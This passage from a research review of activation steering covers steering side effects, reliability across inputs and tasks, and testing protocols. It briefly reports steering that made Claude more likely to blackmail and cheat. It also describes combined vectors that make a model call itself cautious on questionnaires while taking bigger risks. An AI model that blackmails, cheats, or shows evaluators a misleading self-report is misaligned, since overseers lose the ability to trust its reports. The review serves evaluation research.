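Steering one trait often changed a second trait when steering the second didn't change the first, as in the example with the neuron. Sometimes the two effects were opposite. In Gemma 3 4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering it to disclose uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs of traits with significant effects both ways, 18 to 26 per cent had effects with opposite signs. The overlap v · u can't predict these differences, because it is the same whichever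 trait you steer. Cosine similarity explained at most 19 per cent of the variation in side effects, and the best of several refinements explained 23 per cent. A low similarity between a steering vector and a safety-related direction is therefore poor evidence that the vector is safe.

Ong and colleagues' own prediction uses about 1,300 to 2,000 unsteered answers. From these they estimate a matrix W, which approximates how a change at the steered layer will look a few layers later, and train a linear probe r to recognise each behaviour there. The prediction is

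predicted side effect = (Wv) · r

This is the approximation α(v · s) again, with s estimated from ordinary text and α left out. For the tenth of side effects that it predicted to be largest, it predicted the direction correctly 68 to 78 per cent of the time, compared with 50 to 58 per cent for always guessing the more common direction.

The method was worse at predicting the size of a side effect, which depended mostly on which behaviour the researchers measured. Some behaviours were easy to disturb whatever they steered. These predictions could help a developer decide what to test first, but they are wrong too often to replace the tests. The scores also call for caution. Two LLM judges agreed closely with each other, but when one of the researchers rated 15 behaviours without seeing the judge's scores, the researcher's rankings matched the judge's well enough to meet a preset standard for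 only four behaviours.

### Choosing the least disturbing change

Another approach is to look for a different change that has the same intended effect. In May 2026, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, proposed measuring the damage from replacing an activation h with a new one, x, as

damage = (x − h)ᵀΣ(x − h)

Here Σ is a table of the average product of each pair of numbers in the model's activations on ordinary text. A change counts as more damaging if it is along a direction in which activations are usually large, on the assumption that the model uses such directions more.

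Suppose the trait direction is (0.6, 0.8), and that on ordinary text the activation's first number has an average square of 1, its second has an average square of 16, and the two are uncorrelated. To raise the projection by 5, plain addition changes the activation by (3, 4), and the damage is 1 × 3² + 16 × 4² = 265. A change of (7.5, 0.625) also raises the projection by 5, since 0.6 × 7.5 + 0.8 × 0.625 = 5, but its damage is only 62.5. This change is larger overall, but it does less damage because it barely alters the second number, which the model relies on more.

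The actual method, COAST, also keeps the activation's length fixed and sets a target for its cosine similarity with the trait direction. No simple formula gives the best adjusted activation under these conditions, so COAST approaches it in small steps. These steps make the model 0.9 to 4 per cent slower than it is without steering.

Nguyen and colleagues tested one behaviour in four models and also ran six short tests of knowledge and reasoning. COAST was up to 20 per cent more accurate than plain addition at the same level of steering success. In Qwen 2.5 14B, accuracy on all six tests fell as the damage measure rose, with correlations stronger than −0.9. But the researchers got these data points by varying the steering strength, and stronger steering increases both the damage measure and the errors, so a simpler measure, such as the length of the change, might have correlated just as well.

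Plain rotation is a more informative comparison. It turns the activation towards the trait direction and keeps its length fixed, but ignores Σ. COAST's average accuracy was within 0.4 points of rotation's in every model, higher in two and lower in two. COAST's steering success was higher in three models, by 0.2 to 2.1 points. Each test had only 100 questions, so differences this small are weak evidence that either method is better. Most of COAST's advantage over plain addition therefore seems to come from keeping the activation's length fixed, which is much easier to do than the full COAST method.

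### Random vectors as a control

When steering lowers a score, the cause could be the vector's direction or just its size. Adding a random vector of equal length helps distinguish these causes. If the random vector does the same damage, the steering is too strong, and reducing its strength may fix the problem. If only the trait vector does the damage, the researcher should check whether it overlaps with other directions or was derived from confounded examples.

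Ong and colleagues ran a small control with random vectors, which changed the judge's scores by only about 0.007 points, even at 7.5 times the usual strength. The typical significant side effect was about 30 times as large, so steering strength can't explain these side effects.

A random vector is a lenient control, though. In a space with 1,600 dimensions, its overlap with any given direction is typically about 1/√1600, or 0.025, so adding a random vector of length 100 moves the activations only about 2.5 along each trait's direction. A vector for an unrelated trait is more likely to lie along directions that the model uses, so adding one of the same length is a stricter test of whether an effect is specific to honesty or anger.

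### What to test

A developer who has chosen a vector and a strength could run these tests before using it:

1. Measure knowledge with a benchmark such as MMLU, using enough questions. On a test with 100 questions, a score of 80 per cent has a standard error of 4 points, so a loss of 2 points could easily go unnoticed.
2. Have a judge compare steered and unsteered answers to ordinary open-ended requests. Knowledge scores can understate the damage, as they did when researchers steered Llama towards honesty.
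3. Check fluency by counting repeated phrases and measuring how improbable the unsteered model finds the text. Ong and colleagues rejected strengths that raised this second measure, called perplexity, by more than 20 per cent. An angry reply can be improbable and still be fluent, so read some of the answers too.
4. Score unrelated traits, including sycophancy, bias and political views, on prompts where they have a chance to appear. Correct for the number of traits, because 66 tests at the usual 5 per cent threshold would produce about three false alarms even if steering had no side effects.
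5. Repeat all of these tests with several random vectors of equal length and one vector for an unrelated trait, at the same layers and on the same tokens.

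## Testing a control on new prompts, tasks and models

A vector can pass every test for side effects and still fail to change the intended trait on a new prompt. Researchers usually report the average change in a trait over many inputs, which is a poor guide to the effect on any one input. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) steered a model on 36 behaviours. The average effect was in the intended direction, but steering had the opposite effect on about a third of the inputs. A vector that works on one kind of task may also fail on another, and one that changes how a model describes itself may not change how the model acts.

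### What an average can hide

Here is an invented example. A developer adds a "calm" vector to a customer-service model and scores its replies for calmness, out of 100.

| Customer's message | Without steering | With steering | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late delivery | 55 | 85 | +30 |
| Forgotten password | 50 | 75 | +25 |
| Change of address | 40 | 60 | +20 |
| Billing error | 45 | 60 | +15 |
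| Accusation of fraud | 50 | 40 | −10 |
| Threat to sue | 60 | 40 | −20 |
| Average | 50 | 60 | +10 |

The average rises by 10 points, but two of the six replies become less calm, and those are the two where calm matters most. The developer would miss this by reading only the bottom row.

Some of these changes could be luck, because the model draws its words at random and wrote only one reply per message. Even if the vector did nothing, scores would fall on roughly half of the messages. To find real reversals, researchers need either several replies to each message or a measurement that doesn't depend on sampling.

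### The first systematic evidence

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, avoided sampling by using multiple-choice questions. They tested 40 datasets, mostly about an assistant's personality and opinions, on Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat. Each question had one answer that showed the trait and one that didn't. For each dataset they computed a difference of means, then measured

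d = logit of the trait answer − logit of the other answer

A logit is the score a model gives a token before converting scores into probabilities. Raising d by 1 multiplies the odds of the trait answer by about 2.7. The researchers measured d at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a straight line, whose slope they call steerability. A negative slope means adding the vector makes the trait answer less likely.

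In every dataset, steerability varied widely between inputs and was negative for some of them, meaning that the steering vector shifted the model's behavior opposite to the intended direction. In several datasets, this happened for almost half of the inputs. A random vector would also do this for about half, so on those datasets the steering vector was hardly better than chance at getting the direction right.

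Part of the variation came from whether the trait answer was labelled A or B, rather than from the trait itself. The researchers had shuffled the answers so that the trait answer was equally often A and B, which should have stopped the vector from representing a letter. But it was still easier to steer towards B in a dataset about accepting changes to the model's goals, and towards A in one about self-awareness. Some datasets had a similar bias between "Yes" and "No".

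Suppose that steering raises d by 3 when the trait answer is B and lowers it by 1 when it is A. On a balanced test, the average effect is +1, which looks like success even though steering moves half of the questions the wrong way because of their labels. Balancing the examples doesn't remove this bias, which Tan and colleagues found even though they had balanced theirs. For many datasets, the letters and words explained only some of the variation, and the rest is still unexplained.

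They then added an instruction to show the trait or to avoid it, either in the system prompt or in the user's message, and steered with a vector they had found under a different instruction or none. Datasets that were easy to steer with the original prompts were usually easy to steer with the new ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen.

Those rank correlations can make transfer look better than it is, because they compare only the order of the datasets. They would be 1 even if the new prompts halved every effect. The average effect was weaker with the new prompts, particularly in Qwen. Transfer also tended to be worse when the unsteered model behaved differently under the two prompts, though this relationship was weak (−0.26 in Llama and −0.46 in Qwen). This matters because people mostly want to steer a model towards things it doesn't already do.

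### Predicting which behaviours will respond

Braun and colleagues tried seven ways of writing contrast pairs for Llama 2 7B Chat, varying whether they included an instruction, five worked examples, or the answer already filled in. No format was clearly best. The share of inputs that moved the wrong way varied less by format (29 to 43 per cent) than by behaviour (3 to 50 per cent).

The seven formats gave quite different vectors for the same questions, with cosine similarities as low as 0.07, yet they tended to succeed and fail on the same behaviours. More data wouldn't have helped much either, because in Braun's thesis, which covers the same 36 behaviours, about 150 pairs were enough for a stable vector on most of them.

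Two measurements of the contrast pairs did predict success. The first is how well the pairs agree, meaning the cosine similarity between each pair's activation difference and the steering vector, which is the average of those differences. If two differences are (2, 1) and (2, −1), their average is (2, 0) and the similarity is 0.89 for both. If they are (1, 3) and (1, −3), the average is (1, 0) and the similarity is only 0.32, so the average describes neither pair well.

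The other measurement is how far apart the two groups of activations are when projected onto the steering vector:

d′ = |μ⁺ − μ⁻| / √((σ₊² + σ₋²) / 2)

Here μ⁺ and μ⁻ are the average projections with and without the trait, and σ₊ and σ₋ are the corresponding standard deviations. If the averages are 6 and 2 and both standard deviations are 1, d′ is 4. If both standard deviations are 4 instead, d′ is 1. For bell-shaped distributions, a boundary halfway between the averages would misclassify about 2 per cent of examples in the first case and 31 per cent in the second.

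Behaviours with higher agreement or a higher d′ had larger average effects and fewer reversals. Braun reports that both relationships are statistically significant. Even for the six easiest behaviours, about 10 to 23 per cent of inputs moved the wrong way, depending on the format.

A researcher can compute both numbers before steering, but shouldn't try to raise them. Adding an instruction to the pairs raised their agreement considerably but didn't make the vectors steer better, probably because the same instruction appears in every pair and adds the same component to every difference. Agreement is therefore useful for comparing behaviours within one prompt format, but not for choosing a format. The evidence comes from one 2023 model and multiple-choice questions.

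Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, reports a stronger predictor of steering's effect for facts. The predictor scores each layer by how often the correct next word ranks first when the logit lens is applied to the model's activations. In five models, the best layer's score had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with the effect of steering across 24 sets of prompts with two possible answers. On Llama 8B, steering towards a continent raised the probability of the target word by 0.77, while steering concepts related to odd and even numbers typically changed it by less than 0.01.

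When Billa compared sets with different numbers of answers and different prompt formats, the correlation fell to 0.18 and was no longer significant. The method also needs a single correct next word, which an honest or angry reply doesn't have. It may still be useful for checking a factual concept on a small model first, because scores from a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters predicted the effects in Llama 8B almost as well as Llama's own scores did.

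How well steering works also depends on what the model can already do. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) tested vectors for 12 simple tasks, such as putting a verb in the past tense, in six models. A model's accuracy without steering correlated with its accuracy under steering (0.72 to 0.87), which suggests that the vectors bring out existing abilities rather than add new ones. Success at naming the category a word belongs to ranged from 8.5 per cent in one model to 90.2 per cent in another. The model therefore clearly matters for some tasks, although Tan and colleagues had concluded that steerability depends mostly on the dataset, because the same datasets were easy to steer in both of their models (a rank correlation of 0.77).

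*Look Before You Steer* tried to predict how strongly each sparse feature must be steered to raise a model's refusal rate by 10 points. Features whose directions had close neighbours in the dictionary generally needed less strength, perhaps because pushing one also pushes its neighbours. The rank correlation between closeness and the strength needed reached −0.55 in Gemma 2 9B but was no stronger than −0.27 in Llama 3.1 8B. The correlation might help a researcher decide which features to try first, but it doesn't predict how much strength each one needs.

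### Spotting failure after a few words

A developer could also start generating an answer and check early whether the steering is working. In *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) generated 1.4 million steered answers from three small models, covering 150 concepts and 50 prompts. An LLM judge marked each answer as too weakly steered, successfully steered, or steered so strongly that it made no sense.

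Only 11 to 23 per cent of answers were successful, depending on the model and method. This rate covers every strength the researchers tried, including many that were too low or too high, so it understates how often a well-chosen strength works. It also shows that the right strength is easy to miss. Some concepts worked over a wide range of strengths, but for others a small increase took the answers from unaffected to nonsensical. The prompt also mattered, but less.

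Fan and colleagues predicted the outcome of steering by having the steered model generate up to six tokens, running the same tokens through the model without steering, and comparing the activations. A classifier trained on these comparisons had an average F1 score of about 0.80 across the three outcomes for concepts seen in training, and about 0.72 for new concepts. Using the classifier, they found steering strengths that were close to the best while generating far less text.

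### Transfer to a new task

Most researchers test a vector on the same kind of prompt they used to find and tune it. In *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026) used Anthropic's persona-vector method to make 36 vectors for writing styles. They chose the layer and strength using short questions, such as how to improve at public speaking. Then they tested the same settings on a different task, writing summaries and emails based on a given text, with Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B.

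On the short questions, bullet points, formal tone and capital letters worked well in both models, but rhyme and screenplay format did not. Many styles became weaker on the new tasks, more often in summaries than in emails. Addressing the reader as "you" and using headers transferred poorly in both models, while tweet style became much stronger. Because the change differed between styles, a developer can't assume a fixed loss and raise the strength to compensate.

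The researchers scored the short questions and the new tasks with different judges on different scales, so part of the apparent change could come from the scoring. But that difference wouldn't easily explain why scores fell for some styles and rose for another.

The test setup can also strongly affect results for capital letters. In Fan and colleagues' study, formatting concepts such as capitals and emojis succeeded about half as often as broader styles. Subbiah and colleagues tuned the strength for each style, whereas Fan and colleagues counted results at every strength. A style that works only in a narrow range of strengths would therefore do well in the first test and badly in the second.

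The best strength may also change with the task. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (Pinto, 2026) measured refusals in two models working as agents and in single chat replies. To reach half of the full effect, Llama 3.1 8B needed about 20% more strength as an agent than in a chat reply, while Gemma 3 12B needed nearly 40% less.

### What a model says and what it does

Personality questionnaires are an easy way to test a trait, but a steered model that describes itself as cautious may not act cautiously. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) checked this in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* by applying the same vector, at the same layers and strength, while a model answered questionnaires and while it made risky choices.

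In one task, the model decided how many cards to turn over, gaining points for each but risking a loss. In the other, it decided how many times to pump up a balloon that might burst. One questionnaire covered general personality, and the researchers scored it by how closely the answers matched a typical risk-taker's. The other asked directly about willingness to take risks. The models were Qwen 2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Ministral 3 8B.

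The researchers made vectors in nine ways, which fall into four groups:

- Instructions for the task, such as "Flip as many cards as possible" (two methods).
- The model's own choices, comparing situations in which it took more and less risk (two methods).
- Descriptions of a risk-taking person, with no mention of the task (three methods).
- General personality profiles typical of risk-takers, with no mention of risk (two methods).

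Each vector's effect was the change in the answers between subtracting and adding it, divided by the standard deviation of that change for random vectors. An effect had to exceed 3.5 to count.

| Source of the vector | Median effect on choices | Median effect on questionnaires |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions for the task | 6.2 | 6.9 (personality), 33.4 (risk) |
| The model's own choices | 42.1 | 1.8 |
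| Descriptions of a risk-taker | 0.7 | 6.6 |
| Personality profiles | 0.4 | 8.9 |

Vectors from descriptions and profiles made the models describe themselves as risk-takers but didn't change their choices in any of the 40 combinations of method, model and task. Raising the strength up to eightfold didn't help. Vectors from the model's own choices made the models take more risks but didn't make them describe themselves as risk-takers.

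Only the task instructions affected both, and Kocielnik and colleagues suspected that this was partly because of their wording. "Flip as many cards as possible" is an instruction to choose a large number as well as to take risks. They built 12 directions for such shortcuts, including large quantities and the wording of the task, and removed the vectors' projections onto them. The instruction vectors then kept 32 per cent of their effect on choices, which was no longer distinguishable from a random vector's effect. The vectors from the model's own choices kept 74 per cent.

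The vectors that changed choices were also nearly at right angles to those that changed questionnaire answers. Each vector kept 92 to 102 per cent of its effect after the researchers removed what it shared with the other kind. The two kinds of vector are therefore largely separate where the researchers added them, though later layers probably use some of the same steps to produce any numerical answer.

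Because the directions are separate, it is possible to set them against each other. The researchers combined a vector for choices, B, with one for self-description, S:

v = (1 − β)B ± βS, scaled back to length 1

If B is (1, 0), S is (0, 1) and β is 0.5, the plus sign gives (0.71, 0.71), which increases both chosen and self-reported risk-taking. The minus sign gives (0.71, −0.71), so the model should take more risks while describing itself as more cautious. In the experiments, the model's choices and self-descriptions moved together in 91 per cent of cases with the plus sign, and in opposite directions in 69 to 89 per cent of cases with the minus sign, depending on the model. Someone with access to a model's activations could therefore make it look cautious on a questionnaire while it takes bigger risks.

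### What follows for claims about traits

None of these vectors seems to control a single disposition to take risks that shows up in everything the model says and does. Even the vectors from the models' own choices, which had by far the largest effect on conduct, kept only 7 per cent of that effect on the task they didn't come from. If a vector makes a model turn over more cards but barely changes how far it pumps a balloon, its effect is closer to a habit in one game than to a general taste for risk.

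A vector can also change traits other than the one it is named for. All five agent-trait vectors in *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* mainly made the agent more autonomous, and each changed some other trait at least as much as its intended one. The persistence vector raised autonomy by 1.29 standard deviations and persistence by only 0.52. Its label came from the examples used to find it, and a test that measured only persistence would have seemed to confirm that label.

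The split between what a model says and what it does may not apply to every trait. Anthropic derived its "desperate" vector from stories, not from Claude's own choices, and steering with it still made blackmail and cheating more common. Claude is probably far larger than the models in the risk study, and it could plan in writing before it acted. Kocielnik and colleagues read each choice from the probabilities of the possible answers, so a model that described itself as a risk-taker could not reason from that description to a bolder choice. Their result may not hold for long agent tasks, which they didn't test.

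The honesty vector that helped the crewmates win *Among Us* fits the pattern better, because it was built from replies where the model was actually honest or evasive. If behavior is what matters, it seems sensible to build the vector from examples of behavior and then test it on a different task.

### Six kinds of generality

A claim that a vector "generalises" could mean that it works with new wording, a new task, a longer conversation, another language, a fine-tuned copy of the same model or a different model. Success in one of these cases is weak evidence of success in the others.

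The broadest direct test covered here is Tan and colleagues' test of new wording, which used 40 datasets. Direct tests on new tasks gave less encouraging results, both for writing styles and for risky choices.

There is less evidence about long conversations. Herbster and colleagues' honesty vectors kept working over five turns of conversation about a scandal, but that is short compared with a day's work by an agent. Over longer runs, errors could build up as the context fills with the model's own steered text, or the model could return to its usual behavior. Wehner and colleagues list long-form generation as one area where steering methods still need to improve.

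Researchers have directly tested vectors for a few traits in other languages and in fine-tuned copies of a model. For example, an English "conspiracy theorist" vector worked in Chinese, and an honesty vector worked after harmful fine-tuning. These results are promising but cover too few traits to support a general rule.

Testing a control on another model can mean repeating the procedure on that model or moving the vector itself into it. Most of the evidence here concerns repeating the procedure. For example, replications of Anthropic's emotion study reproduced the vectors' meanings better than their effects. Moving a vector is harder because it requires a way to translate between the two models' activations. A list of 1,600 numbers can't be added to one of 4,096, and even if the lengths match, the same position may not mean the same thing in both models.

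### A protocol

Suppose a developer wants to use a "caution" vector in an agent that spends money.

1. Define the trait as something the agent does, such as asking before a large purchase. Describing itself as careful is a separate outcome.
2. Keep whole tasks back for the final test, not just questions. For instance, find the vector with travel bookings, choose the layer and strength with office supplies, and test those settings unchanged on software subscriptions.
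3. Run each test input several times with and without steering, and record the change for each input. Report the share that moved the wrong way and the worst cases along with the average. With 200 inputs, a true share of one third has a standard error of about 3 points.
4. Look for what the reversed inputs have in common, such as the order of the options, the length of the prompt or the size of the purchase. Swap the order of the options and check whether the result changes.
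5. Do the same with random vectors of equal length, and reject the caution vector if it does no better.
6. Rewrite the prompts, including some that encourage the agent to be bold, since a vector is most useful when the prompt pulls the other way.
7. Score purchases and questionnaire answers separately. If the agent calls itself cautious and keeps overspending, the vector has failed.
8. Repeat the test for every language, model version and conversation length in which the agent will work, and limit any claim about the vector to those.
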